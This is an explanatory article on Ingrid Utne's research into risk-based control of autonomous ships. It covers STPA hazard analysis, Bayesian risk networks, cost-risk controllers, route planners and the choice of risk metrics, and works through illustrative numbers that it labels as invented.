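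## How would she have autonomous vessels assess risk, and what have tests shown?

Utne wants autonomous vessels to assess risk themselves through supervisory risk control, in which the control system uses risk models to make choices. She and her colleagues have tested this mostly in simulation, with some trials on the water. The control systems made sensible choices in the tests, and the latest route planner made them fast enough for use at sea. Nobody has yet shown that vessels controlled this way have fewer accidents.

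She explained the idea to a general audience in Norwegian SciTech News in June 2024. She said that many people who work on control systems and AI already treat the distance between vessels as a risk factor, but a ship can also run aground, catch fire, capsize or sink. She suggested that a vessel could use several risk models, along with information such as the weather forecast, to decide whether to speed up or slow down. These other risks are also why she objects to bringing in risk analysts late. If engineers have already built a control system around distances, it can't use an analyst's warnings about fire or capsizing.

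In the same interview, she said that autonomy was still relatively immature. Since then, in May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The code sets goals for making these ships as safe as conventional ones, according to IMO (2026). It took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

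The code makes Utne's subject more pressing, though it does not make the technology mature. Gezer and colleagues note that the code requires someone to verify that an operation is safe enough, and that person needs a way to assess its risk.

### From hazards to a risk model

The 2020 paper *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* describes how to build an online risk model. The analyst uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards, then turns the results into a Bayesian belief network.

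STPA comes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who views accidents as failures of control. This approach suits ships that depend on software, because one program may control equipment that engineers have kept apart. Putting two engines in separate rooms protects a ship from losing both to a fire in one room, but not from a faulty command that stops both.

Utne and her co-authors tried the method on an uncrewed ship with a human supervisor ashore. The STPA has four steps:

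1. **Describe how the ship is controlled.** The supervisor plans the voyage, a guidance system adjusts the route along the way, and other systems run the engines and steering. To adjust the route safely, the guidance system needs to know where obstacles are, what they are and what they are likely to do.
2. **Name the hazard.** Here, the ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The guidance system may send the ship too close to an obstacle, update the route too late or not update it at all. The ship may also fail to follow a safe update.
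4. **Work out how each unsafe action could happen.** For an update that sends the ship too close to an obstacle, the researchers found seven scenarios.

In one of these scenarios, the guidance system misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship. Because an iceberg will not turn to avoid a collision as a cargo ship might, the system predicts its movements wrongly and chooses a route that passes too close. Poor visibility and unreliable classification software make this error more likely.

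The analyst then builds the network from the same chain of events. Its arrows follow the reasoning in the STPA, running from causes to scenarios, then to the unsafe control action and finally to the hazard. Misclassifying an obstacle leads to an unsafe route only through a wrong prediction, so the arrow from "obstacle classification" goes to "prediction of obstacle intention", not straight to the unsafe update. The analyst then fills in the probabilities, decides which causes the ship can measure at sea and sets how often to update them.

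An example with invented numbers shows how a change in visibility affects the network's estimate of risk. Suppose the system misclassifies 1% of obstacles in clear weather and 10% in fog. It wrongly predicts the movements of 60% of misclassified obstacles and 5% of the others. A wrong prediction leads to an unsafe route 20% of the time, and a correct prediction does so 1% of the time. The probability of an unsafe route is about 2.1% in clear weather and 3.0% in fog, so the ship can slow down when the fog arrives, before it has misclassified anything.

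The researchers wanted to show how to get from STPA to a network. They left the probabilities for later and did not validate the model. With the states they suggest, the table for the unsafe route update alone needs 162 rows, and experts would have to supply many of the values. The network also covers only one of the four unsafe control actions. A full model would have to combine several such networks, and STPA does not rank the control actions by importance.

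The analyst also has to decide how much detail to include in the model. For example, it could give the ship's positioning equipment a fixed reliability, or check the signal from each sensor and respond when the satellite signal disappears. The second version would be more useful in an emergency but needs more data and computing.

### Weighing risk against cost

A ship can always reduce its risk by staying in port, so a control system also has to account for the cost of safety. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) built a controller that weighs risk against operating costs when choosing which machinery to run, which control mode to use and how fast to go.

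In a simplified, invented example, a grounding would cost $5 million. Sailing fast on one engine costs $2,000 in fuel and time, and sailing slowly on two costs $2,500. In rough weather, the chance of grounding is 1 in 5,000 at the higher speed and 1 in 25,000 at the lower. Adding the expected loss from grounding brings the totals to $3,000 and $2,700, so the controller slows down and starts the second engine. In calm weather, the chances fall to 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000. The totals are then $2,100 and $2,550, so the controller chooses the faster option.

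In their case study, Johansen and Utne found that the controller could choose the best combination of machinery, control mode and speed as conditions changed along a route. Which combination is best depends on the risk model and the costs people put into it. If a grounding in the example cost $2 million instead of $5 million, the controller would have the ship sail fast in rough weather too.

The next year, the ORCAS researchers compared a controller of this kind with a real crewed ship. For *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, they added an electronic chart and used data from two routes along the coast. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crewed ship's. They also checked the system against safety and performance requirements using a formal method, which can cover situations that did not occur on the two routes.

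The similarity is encouraging, since an experienced crew's habits are a reasonable standard for ordinary sailing. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, which are rare on any two routes, and it cannot show that the controller is safer than the crew. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) presents a way to turn a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical control problem and acknowledges that autonomous ships still need human supervisors for safety.

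### Planning a route

The two route planners that Utne and her colleagues published in 2026 use a risk network thousands of times in a single search. Each planner starts from the vessel's position, picks random points in the water and connects each new point to others nearby, so that a tree of possible routes grows towards the destination. When it finds a better way to reach a point, it replaces the old connection.

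The later planner, from November 2026, calculates a risk score at points along each possible connection. The network first estimates how likely a collision or grounding is to have consequences at each of five severity levels. Gezer and colleagues gave each level a weight and divided the weights by the highest one to keep the score between 0 and 1.

| Severity | Examples | Weight | Weight divided by 256 |
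|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or light contact without damage | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | Cosmetic damage | 4 | 0.016 |
| Moderate | Damage to the hull or rudder, minor injuries | 16 | 0.063 |
| Critical | Hull breach, serious injuries | 64 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of life or of the vessel | 256 | 1 |

The risk of one hazardous event, r_h, is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight:

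r_h = Σ (probability × severity weight)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grounding has a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences and a 40% chance of critical ones. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.2. If the same calculation gives 0.1 for a collision, the planner combines the two like this:

r = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

This is above the limit of 0.15, so the planner would reject the connection and look for another. The score also depends on the vessel's heading and time of arrival. A place that is dangerous now may be safe in two minutes, once another ship has passed.

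The formula for combining the two events treats them as independent, although bad weather can make both more likely. With only two events, this probably makes little difference. If the scores were ordinary probabilities, the combined figure would be between 0.2 (if the less likely event happened only when the other did) and 0.3 (if the two never happened together).

The severity weights matter more. They make cosmetic damage that is certain to happen count the same as a 1-in-64 chance of losing a life or the vessel, and few ship owners would consider those equally bad. Gezer and colleagues suggest that other measures could give more weight to severe but unlikely outcomes.

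The limit of 0.15 is also hard to interpret. The researchers did not calibrate the network to accident data, so the limit does not correspond to any known accident rate. Taken literally, it would allow an unacceptable 15% chance of a catastrophe at a single point.

Utne and her co-authors had anticipated this difficulty in 2020. IMO's guidelines for new ships propose a limit of one death per 10,000 crew members a year, but a control system cannot use a yearly limit directly. Spread evenly over a year of continuous sailing, the limit would be about 5 in 100 billion for each crew member during each 17-second planning cycle, which is too small to check against accident records. A yearly limit also does not determine whether a ship may accept a few risky minutes to get into harbour before a storm.

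Computing speed also limits the planner. In 17 seconds it can do about 88,000 risk calculations, enough for a tree of roughly 1,640 points. Doubling the number of points would take about four times as many calculations. To save time, the planner checks at most three places on each connection, so it can miss a short dangerous stretch between those places.

The earlier planner, from February 2026, measures risk more simply, as the probability of a collision or grounding regardless of severity. In Kaya and colleagues' simulations, only the most cautious setting reported brought the mean hazard probability to zero. Under the other settings, the risk varied more from run to run. When distance had a weight of 0.3, for example, the standard deviation of the hazard probability was 0.097, more than twice the mean.

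The cautious routes could still have carried risk despite the zero, because Kaya and colleagues gave the network information on only five factors: distance to shore, water depth, how close another vessel would come, and whether each vessel was on a dangerous course. All five concern position or course, so this planner is still close to the distance-based approach that Utne criticised in 2024. The November planner adds weather, traffic and the rescue resources available, but both planners consider only collisions and groundings, not fire or capsizing.

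### Choosing a risk metric

Both planners ran only in simulation, where the researchers decide how the other vessels move and what the sensors can detect. By June 2024, Utne's group had also experimented on the water with Grethe, her department's unmanned surface vessel. She said the next step was more thorough field testing with several vessels at once.

Kristensen and colleagues used both simulations and field trials in the Trondheimsfjord for their 2025 study. An autonomous surface vessel followed an autonomous underwater vehicle, and the researchers compared three risk metrics for planning the surface vessel's path:

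- **Hazardous event probability:** how likely an accident is.
- **Expected economic loss:** the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost.
- **Individual risk:** how likely a particular person is to die.

They found that the choice of metric affected the planned path. For example, a hypothetical vessel might have to choose between a shallow channel where it may run aground, a bay full of kayaks and a shipping lane, and the metric could affect which route it takes.

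| Route | Chance of an accident | Cost of an accident | Expected loss | Chance that an accident kills someone | Overall chance of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow channel | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | 0% | 0% |
| Bay with kayaks | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Shipping lane | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 | 1% | 0.005% |

Based on the same information, the shipping lane has the lowest chance of an accident, the bay has the lowest expected loss, and the shallow channel has the lowest chance of a death. An engineer who picks expected loss because it is easy to compare with fuel costs therefore sends the vessel through the bay, where people are kayaking, perhaps without realizing it.

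The trials are important because they tested how a metric affects a vessel's decisions on the water rather than in a simulator. But a few trips in one fjord could not show which metric prevents the most accidents.

In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Utne argues that a useful metric has to combine information about place and time, cover both immediate and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. Reducing immediate risk can increase long-term risk. For example, a vessel waiting outside a busy harbour may be safe for the next few minutes, but if its battery is running down, each minute of waiting makes it more likely to end up adrift.

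The November 2026 planner meets some of these requirements. It combines place and time by predicting where other vessels will be when its own vessel arrives. But its network does not show how uncertain its probabilities are. A score of 0.1 looks the same whether it is based on years of data or an expert's guess, and a human supervisor deciding whether to intervene would want to know which.
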